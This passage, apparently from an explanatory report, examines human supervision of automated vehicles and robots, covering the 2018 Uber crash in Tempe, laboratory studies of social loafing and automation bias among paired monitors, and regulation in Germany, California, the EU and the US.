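| A colleague in the room | Nobody notices that she is dozing or looking at her phone | Nobody questions a wrong diagnosis | She can't ask for a second opinion, but she can't leave the decision to somebody else either |
| Contact with the robots' surroundings | No horn or jolt brings her attention back | She knows only what the cameras and sensors show | Danger may feel less real to her, or poor pictures may make her stop robots too often |
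| Anyone who reviews the work | Inattention has no consequences until something goes wrong | She repeats mistakes that nobody points out | Nobody blames her for a needless stop, but nobody notices the stop she should have made |

Most of this table is based on reasoning, some of which supports opposite conclusions. Experiments on pairs give some evidence about colleagues and review, but there is less evidence about contact with the surroundings. The DARPA commanders had trouble with late position data, but that doesn't show how much better a person at the site would have done.

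Working with a colleague at another site falls between working alone and working side by side. Distance may encourage *social loafing*, in which people make less effort when they share responsibility for a result. According to *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, Alnuaimi and colleagues gave a brainstorming task to 140 people in 32 teams and attributed the effect of team size and distance on loafing partly to a diffused sense of responsibility. Because brainstorming is not much like watching robots, this is only a reason to test remote pairs before relying on them.

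### The crash in Tempe

In 2018, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing automated cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March, one of them hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The supervisor, whose job title was "vehicle operator", sat in the driver's seat. She had to watch the road and the automation and take over in an emergency. She supervised one car, not a team, and did so from inside it, so she was not cut off from its surroundings. But she worked alone and, in practice, nobody reviewed her work.

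The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber used two people per car when the supervisor involved in the crash began her training. One watched the road from the driver's seat. The other, an "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, the company gave both jobs to one person. A new tablet had made notes easier to enter, and smaller crews allowed Uber to run more cars. The supervisor began training for the single-person role on 25 October, about five months before the crash.

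A camera inside the car recorded where she looked. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. On the first lap of the route she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began 6 seconds before the impact, and she looked up about 1 second before it.

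The NTSB estimates that an attentive person would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The software gave the supervisor no useful warning. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, delayed its response for one second, as designed, and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

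Uber banned phones in its test cars and had recordings it could use to enforce the ban, but managers seldom watched them, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 people who had broken the rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this supervisor's recordings before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber encouraged staff to report one another, but after the crew change nobody else was in the car to see what she was doing.

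The NTSB gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of the people in its cars, and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs and crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

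The NTSB did not include the smaller crew in its statement of probable cause, but it concluded in separate findings that reducing the crew to one person had given that person more to do, removed a safeguard and made the poor oversight more harmful. The extra work probably didn't matter here, because the operator had not touched the tablet for the last 19 minutes.

The loss of the second person as a safeguard is a more plausible link. A colleague might have seen the pedestrian, or the operator might have been embarrassed to watch television in front of someone else. But the second person in the old crews also had a laptop to use and might have been typing at that moment, so the case can't show what a second person would have prevented. Investigators would need the rate of missed hazards per mile under each arrangement to find out whether one-person crews were more dangerous in general.

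When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each car. The one in the driver's seat now only watched the road and intervened, while the other took notes and also watched the road. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a manager. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. Because Uber made so many changes at once, it would have been impossible to tell from a better safety record how much the second person contributed.

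### Two people checking the same machine

Engineers often fit a spare component in case the first one fails. If each component fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. When two people know about each other, their failures may not be independent, because each can leave the work to the other.

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals and found no difference in omission or commission errors. A study of aircrews the following year had much the same result. Neither team of researchers measured how often people checked the automation, so they could only guess that the crews had been loafing.

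Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured checking directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. In 2016, at the Technical University of Berlin, they gave 36 people, nearly all students, three simultaneous tasks in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered supplies using mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order, and monitored software that reported the state of a reaction chamber and its planned response. They could check each of the software's 144 decisions by opening two readings, but they had to start within five seconds, or the next chamber would appear.

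Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner and sat with a partition between them. These participants were told that both partners were responsible for the checking, though each did the other two tasks alone, and that only the pair's joint result would count.

| | Decisions fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 112 |
| One person who believed they had a partner | 85 |
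| Both partners together | 125 |

People checked significantly less when they believed they had a partner. The pair's total checking was not significantly higher than one person's alone (p = 0.18), and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person.

The second person may still have helped. Pairs left 19 decisions unchecked, compared with 32 for one person. The test result implies that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 fewer checks by pairs to 31 more. That range is probably too narrow, because the analysis appears to count each pair twice. The study is too small to show whether a second person is useless or fairly useful.

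There is also no sign that partners wasted effort by checking the same decisions. Two people who each check 85 of 144 decisions at random would cover about 119 between them, slightly fewer than the pairs did. The pairs fell short because each partner did less.

The pairs' advantage was clear only in about the first eight of the 48 minutes, as people working alone slightly increased their checking and people with partners slightly reduced theirs. This trend is more worrying than the averages because, if it continued through an eight-hour shift, the second person could end up contributing very little. Nobody has shown that it would continue that long.

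Larger crews could do worse still, according to a calculation by Sagan, who studied nuclear security forces, cited by Cymek and colleagues. If each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15 per cent, two or three people still do better than one, but as the crew grows it eventually does worse than one person.

Because the software in the 2016 experiment never failed, the results show how often people opened the readings, but not whether they would have noticed that something was wrong.

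### How a pair can find no more than one person

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) also measured detection. In two experiments with a similar combination of tasks, people who shared the checking and expected only a joint evaluation found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. The pairs' combined performance was no better than one person's.

A 25 per cent loss alone does not explain this. Suppose a person working alone finds 80 of 100 failures and each partner in a pair finds 60. The invented figures below show how many failures the pair would find together in different circumstances.

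| | Both find it | Only one finds it | Both miss it | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort, independent misses | 64 | 32 | 4 | 96 |
| Less effort, independent misses | 36 | 48 | 16 | 84 |
| Less effort, some shared misses | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

If the partners' misses were independent, the pair would still find 84 failures, compared with 80 for one person working alone. For the pair to do no better than one person, the partners must also be missing some of the same failures. Reduced effort accounts for 12 of the 16 lost detections, and shared misses account for the other four.

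(In a real experiment, a pair that found 84 per cent could easily look no better than a person who found 80, so the Berlin result doesn't prove that partners missed the same failures.)

However, supervisors of robots are likely to miss some of the same failures. Ana and Ben will probably both overlook a robot that stops behind a parked van, because the van blocks the camera they both use. They will also both be busy when a rain shower sets off twenty requests. If they missed exactly the same failures, they would find the same 60, fewer than either would find alone. An employer who pays for two people should therefore have them watch different things. For example, Ben could watch the robots' positions on an independent map while Ana watches the video.

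The experiments also suggest a remedy for reduced effort. Some of the people who shared the task expected individual feedback on their performance afterwards. They checked the automation and found failures about as well as people working alone, and the pairs then did better than one person. This is the strongest result in favour of a second supervisor. Expecting feedback seems to have been enough, so the remedy would be easy to apply if the effect lasts.

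### Checking one after the other

In these experiments, both people watched at the same time. A second person can also check the first one's work afterwards, as some hospitals do with drug doses. There is no time for this check while a robot is crossing a road, but there is for a new route or a stationary robot's request for a detour.

In a pair, the second person's effort can depend on whether they see the first one's answers. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes a 2022 study with Manzey in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. When the second checker could not see the first one's ratings, neither reduced their effort. When the second checker could see them, and the first had been highly reliable, the second checked much less and found fewer defects. The second checker did not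 spend the time saved on the other tasks. In both versions, pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

The second person seems to respond more to the quality of the first person's work than to their reputation. A supervisor who sometimes catches a colleague's mistakes has a reason to keep looking for them. In an earlier study of document checking that Cymek reviews, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In another study, some participants heard that the previous inspector was very experienced, but then saw that this inspector had found only 66 per cent of the flaws. They detected no fewer flaws than participants who had heard nothing.

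The best evidence that a second person helps comes from Cymek's 2024 experiments, which used a single task. Participants searched simulated X-ray images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. In the first experiment, with 60 people, nobody saw anyone else's marks. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets, while pairs found 71 per cent. If two people had each found 40 per cent and missed targets independently, together they would have found about 64 per cent. Pairs also spent about twice as much combined time on each image and made nearly twice as many false alarms, though these were rare (three in 320 images, compared with 1.6 for one person).

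In the second experiment, the second inspector saw scripted marks that supposedly came from a reliable partner. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors, who knew that somebody would see their marks, spent 8.9. Neither group differed significantly from people working alone, who spent 7.6 seconds. In the last quarter of the images, the marks stopped, as if the partner had become tired. Second inspectors then found about as many targets as people working alone, and the pairs again did better than one person.

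Cymek suspects that people loaf less when they have only one task. This would fit Parasuraman and colleagues' finding that complacency appeared only when people had other work to do. The 2016 and 2024 experiments also differed in several other ways, including whether partners worked at the same time, so comparing them can't show whether workload explains the difference in loafing. If it does, a second person is more useful when checking is her only job.

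The results suggest a procedure for questions like the one in Austin. Two agents could have answered without seeing each other's answer, and the car could have stayed where it was if they disagreed. This would roughly double the staff time per question. It would also offer little protection if the mistake came from a misleading picture, because both agents would see the same one.

### When the partner is a robot

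Many supervisors already inspect work after a machine has checked it. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The other half saw marks from a robot arm that they believed had inspected the boards first, though its inspection was simulated. The marks were all correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter the robot left five defects unmarked.

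Students who worked with the robot found 3.3 of these five defects on average, and those working alone found 4.2. But both groups spent the same time searching, uncovered about as much of each board, and gave similar ratings of their effort and sense of responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw, much as some students had done with readings in Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment.

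The evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages alone. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The people working alone had also spent the first three-quarters of the session finding every defect for themselves, so they had more practice.

It is also unclear whether this was social loafing. The group with a robot partner also had a nearly perfect set of marks, which alone could have made them complacent. Researchers could separate the two causes by showing everyone the same marks but telling only some people that they came from a teammate. The right remedy for an employer depends on the cause. If people relax because they feel the responsibility is shared, making each of them answerable for results should help. If they relax because the marks are nearly always right, seeing some wrong marks may work better.

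Both kinds of loss could be larger at work than in the laboratory. In *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023), Onnasch said she expects motivation to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Cymek called for tests with skilled workers in real workplaces.

### Accountability, feedback and surveillance

The promise of individual feedback worked in the Berlin experiments, but telling people that they are accountable doesn't always work. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with opportunities for omission and commission errors. Accountability imposed by the researchers made no significant difference. Later analysis instead linked fewer errors to pilots already feeling accountable for their performance. This doesn't show that feeling accountable made pilots more careful, since careful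 pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Results on accountability are more encouraging. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability as a remedy in two groups of people. Wilkins cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but adds that surprisingly little research has examined accountability where people work with automation.

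A supervisor's decisions also depend on whom they expect to satisfy. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountability often makes people work harder and decide better, but that guessing what a reviewer wants can make their decisions worse. If Ana knows that her manager complains about late deliveries, she may leave robot 9 moving when she would otherwise have stopped it. A manager who reviews only collisions will push her towards needless stops. Reviews should therefore cover both missed and needless stops.

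Cameras that track a supervisor's eyes can detect when she looks away, and Uber's post-crash system would probably have caught the Tempe supervisor's glances at her phone. But if the Berlin researchers are right that the students with the robot looked without seeing, such a camera would have recorded them as working normally. Constant monitoring may also make people anxious and teach them to keep their eyes on the screen while they think about something else. Laboratory sessions of an hour or two can't show the effects of months of monitoring.

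Staged failures measure detection more directly. The software can record which ones Ana finds before she sees Ben's answers, and then tell each of them how they did. But these scores are noisy. A supervisor who finds 80 per cent of failures in the long run will find six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight by chance. A manager who disciplines people over a single bad score will punish some good supervisors. It would be fairer to use the scores for coaching and to act only on a pattern over many shifts.

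Occasional checks of recordings are still worthwhile. Uber had 254 operators and 16 managers in Tempe, so watching a random five-minute clip of each operator every week would have taken about 21 hours in total, or 80 minutes per manager. A clip that short would usually miss an isolated lapse, but it could have caught the Tempe supervisor, who was looking down for a third of the time.

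## Rules on staffing, training and responsibility

Uber decided for itself how many people sat in its test cars and how often a manager watched the recordings. A law can take some of these decisions away from the employer. It can limit the number of robots per person, set qualifications and working hours, restrict where supervisors work, give them authority to stop a robot, require records, and assign responsibility for errors. An inspector can quickly check compliance with most of these rules, but it is harder to check whether supervisors detect failures, respond in time and make the right correction.

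### A fixed ratio or proof of safety

The simplest rule is a ratio of operators to vehicles. Chinese regulators, for example, long required one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that a revised bill in the District of Columbia would let the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles set a ratio too. The department could also limit remote operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence. The bill dates from November 2026 and is not law.

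An inspector can enforce a ratio by counting people and vehicles, without seeing any confidential data. But a ratio doesn't determine how long a robot waits for help. Suppose a rule allows 40 robots per supervisor, each robot sends a request every two hours on average, and each request takes two minutes. Under the same assumptions as for Ana and Ben's queues, the waits would be:

| Staffing at one supervisor per 40 robots | Utilisation | Average wait |
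|---|---|---|
| 1 supervisor, 40 robots | 67 per cent | 4 minutes |
| 10 supervisors in a shared pool, 400 robots | 67 per cent | 6 seconds |
| Either fleet, after a software update doubles the requests | Supervisors can't keep up | Grows all shift |

All these fleets comply with the rule. It also does nothing to ensure that anyone notices a silent failure.

Regulators can instead make the company prove that its staffing is safe, usually in a *safety case*. California's rules define this as a "structured argument, supported by a body of relevant evidence", that the system poses no unreasonable risk. In May 2026, a US House committee released a bill that would take this approach to driverless trucks. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that manufacturers would write their own safety case to show that the trucks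 are at least as safe as trucks with human drivers. Marc Scribner, an analyst at the foundation that publishes Reason, supports this because nobody yet agrees on a performance standard for driverless vehicles or on how to test one.

Supervision is easier to test than driving as a whole, because an employer can stage failures and count how many the supervisors catch. If they catch all of 59 staged failures, a regulator can be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least 95 per cent of failures of that kind. But a team that misses only 2 per cent would fail this test about 70 per cent of the time, so a larger test that allowed a few misses would be fairer. The regulator would also need to limit slow responses, not just the average response time.

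A safety case also has a weakness, because the company that writes it profits if the regulator accepts it. A regulator without the staff to challenge the evidence may approve a safety case because it is well written, even if the evidence is weak. A ratio therefore makes sense as a starting limit for a new service, and the company may exceed it once it can show measured results.

### Germany's technical supervisor

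Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless motor vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Each vehicle must have a *technical supervisor* (*Technische Aufsicht*), a person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres for it. When the vehicle can't continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data let her judge the situation and it wouldn't endanger traffic. This arrangement is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, at which the machine waits for permission.

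The supervisor must also deactivate the driving function "unverzüglich", which in German law means without culpable delay, when the vehicle signals that it is necessary. If the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers straight away and take any steps needed to keep traffic safe.

Almost all of these duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal. A car that misclassifies a cycle lane as a traffic lane sends no signal, so its supervisor can miss the error without breaching these duties. The Act also doesn't limit how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee.

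The Act handles response time better, because it requires the vehicle to signal early enough to give the supervisor time to act. This places the burden on the designer instead of requiring her to be quick. But the Act gives no number of seconds, so somebody still has to measure how long supervisors need. The vehicle must also refuse a manoeuvre she specifies if it would endanger people.

The ordinance implementing the Act, as issued in 2022, required an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, plus training and a driving licence. An engineer may be better at diagnosing a fault, but having a degree doesn't mean she will notice one.

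The Act's rules on records could do more to reveal poor supervision. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must store data whenever the supervisor intervenes and after accidents and near misses. These data include the times of approved manoeuvres and the network delay. An investigator could use them to find slow responses and wrong approvals.

The keeper must also insure the supervisor against liability, so an injured pedestrian's compensation doesn't depend on the supervisor's savings. Criminal responsibility is separate. In March 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber over the Tempe crash. That November, the NTSB criticised how the company oversaw its staff. The supervisor later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

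### Drones flown beyond sight

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the sight of the people responsible for them. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and sent the final text for White House review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the text is still under review and that the legal deadline for the final rule is 7 December 2026. The final text could differ from the proposal, although a Transportation Department official said in July that what was already public was "very much what's coming" (FedScoop, *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*).

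The proposal defines two supervisory roles. Despite its title, the *operations supervisor* has a job closer to a manager's. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the FAA as calling this person "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation of all unmanned aircraft". Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) adds that the operations supervisor is responsible for compliance and adequate staff training.

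According to AirData's *Part 108*, a supervisor called the *flight coordinator* monitors flights as they happen, intervenes when necessary and may oversee several aircraft. But SkyTrade's *Drone Law Expert Guide* reports that a company needs a flight coordinator only where the manufacturer's operating instructions require one. If the final rule keeps this provision, the manufacturer will decide whether anybody has to watch its drones. The manufacturer probably knows best how the aircraft fails, but it can also sell more drones if customers need fewer staff.

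SkyTrade also explains that responsibility would move from the individual pilot, who bears it under the existing small-drone rules, to the company. This is sensible because the company decides how many drones each person oversees and what appears on the screen. Companies would also have to train their staff, keep records and ensure that staff are fit for duty, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Being fit for duty does not ensure vigilance, since laboratory participants missed signals even when they were fresh. None of these duties would require a company to measure how many failures its coordinators catch.

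### California's remote assistants

California adopted new rules for self-driving cars and trucks on 28 April 2026. They include the state's standards for remote staff, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For vehicles under test, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets separate requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers.

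A company must describe its process for deciding "how many agents are required to be available" at a given time. The rule does not set a number of agents or a maximum wait. Unless the regulator asks about surges in demand, a company could comply with a formula that works on an ordinary day but fails during a power cut.

A remote assistant must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop "in its current travel path". This requirement matters because May Mobility told the Senate that its agents had no direct access to braking. But if agents see a car only when it requests help, the ability to stop it will seldom be useful in a silent failure, when the car makes no request.

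The training rule is more promising. Staff may answer only the types of request that the company has trained, tested and certified them to handle. A company could make questions about school buses a separate type and test staff on pictures of real buses with their lights on and off, though the rule doesn't set a pass mark.

Remote assistants need a valid driving licence. The regulator has confirmed that a foreign licence counts, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Remote drivers must meet stricter conditions, including having held a licence for three years and having no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. Their employer must also assess the risk of fatigue.

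Only remote drivers of heavy vehicles have a limit on working hours. They may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period. This limit may prevent exhaustion, but in laboratory studies most of the decline in detection came within the first half-hour of watching. A limit on continuous watching would be more relevant to vigilance.

The clearest performance standard covers responses to emergency services. Since July 2026, companies with driverless cars must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. Companies must also order their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official's message. No such rule existed when the San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on one call. The rule sets no deadline for moving a car that is blocking an ambulance.

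California also requires a safety case for both testing and commercial services. For driverless vehicles, the safety case must cover response times, the average and maximum network delay, and how the information on the screen helps staff understand the situation. This comes closer to what a regulator needs to know than the licence requirements do, provided that the company supports its description with measurements.

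In their monthly public-road reports, companies must include each *immobilisation*, which means that a driverless car has stopped in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. They must say how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked emergency vehicles, but they don't have to report a car that waits 20 minutes for a remote answer and then drives on. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, but by the company's account people had to move only 64 cars. On those figures, about 4 per cent of the long stops would be reportable. The rest include the delays most likely to reveal a shortage of staff.

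If a car breaks a traffic law, the police can now send the company a notice, and the company must respond within 72 hours (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The notice carries no specified penalty, according to the Assembly's paper.

The regulator's new power to restrict a fleet is probably more useful. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when cars run by Cruise, a robotaxi company, blocked emergency crews in 2023, the regulator had to negotiate a voluntary 50 per cent cut in the fleet. It can now order such a cut, and could keep it in place until the company shows that its supervisors can answer requests in time.

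### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems classed as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively", notice anomalies, override their output and halt them with a "stop" button or something similar. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

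Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which it calls *automation bias*. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since many of Manzey and colleagues' participants accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. An employer could try to meet the requirement with a slide in a training course. A better test would be to show supervisors some wrong recommendations and count how many they reject.

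The article sets a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two people must verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because Cymek and Manzey's second checkers relaxed only when they could see a reliable partner's answers.

The Act's reach over robots is limited. It leaves most rules for cars and drones to the EU's vehicle and aviation laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account in future. It may affect robot fleets sooner through software used to manage their supervisors, because its list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. A system that scored Ana's attention from her eye movements could therefore also need human oversight.

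The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The Senate inquiry

Regulators need data to set sensible standards, but robotaxi companies have been reluctant to provide it. On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the findings on 31 March (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

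The companies were fairly open about where their staff work. Only Waymo uses remote assistants abroad. Futurism reports that about half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines and that they need a Philippine driving licence and a specified level of English. The other companies' remote assistants hold US licences, apart from a few at Motional who can't get one because of a disability. Tesla's remote assistants work in Austin or Palo Alto, according to Futurism.

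All seven companies did not disclose how often people help their vehicles, and Aurora and Tesla also gave no figures for network delay. Tesla said that disclosing how often its staff intervene "would necessarily reveal highly sensitive trade secrets". Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say How Often Their "Self‑Driving" Cars Actually Need* reports that Waymo claimed to have "materially reduced" requests for help.

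The companies also argued that remote staff matter less than Senator Markey feared, because the vehicle keeps control and can reject bad advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office replied that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Missy Cummings, whose work with Crandall tested the fan-out formula, told Wired that companies withhold the figures on this help because they would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

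Tesla's argument has some merit, since a competitor could infer how mature the software is from how often cars request help. But a company could keep that figure from the public and still give it to a regulator in confidence. Cummings' inference may also be too strong, because the rate alone doesn't show whether a car that often requests help is less capable than its rivals or more cautious.

A regulator would learn more from the share of help requests left unanswered for longer than a set time, the share of answers that were wrong, and the number of failures in which the car did not request help. Companies can get the first from their logs, but they would have to review recordings, including some from seemingly uneventful trips, to count the other two.

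Markey has asked the federal vehicle-safety regulator to investigate and has announced a bill with standards for remote assistants' location, network delay, qualifications and reporting. Rules on location would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, which School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* notes came from an agent in Michigan. The reporting rules could help prevent similar errors if they required companies to count wrong answers and explain what the agent had seen.
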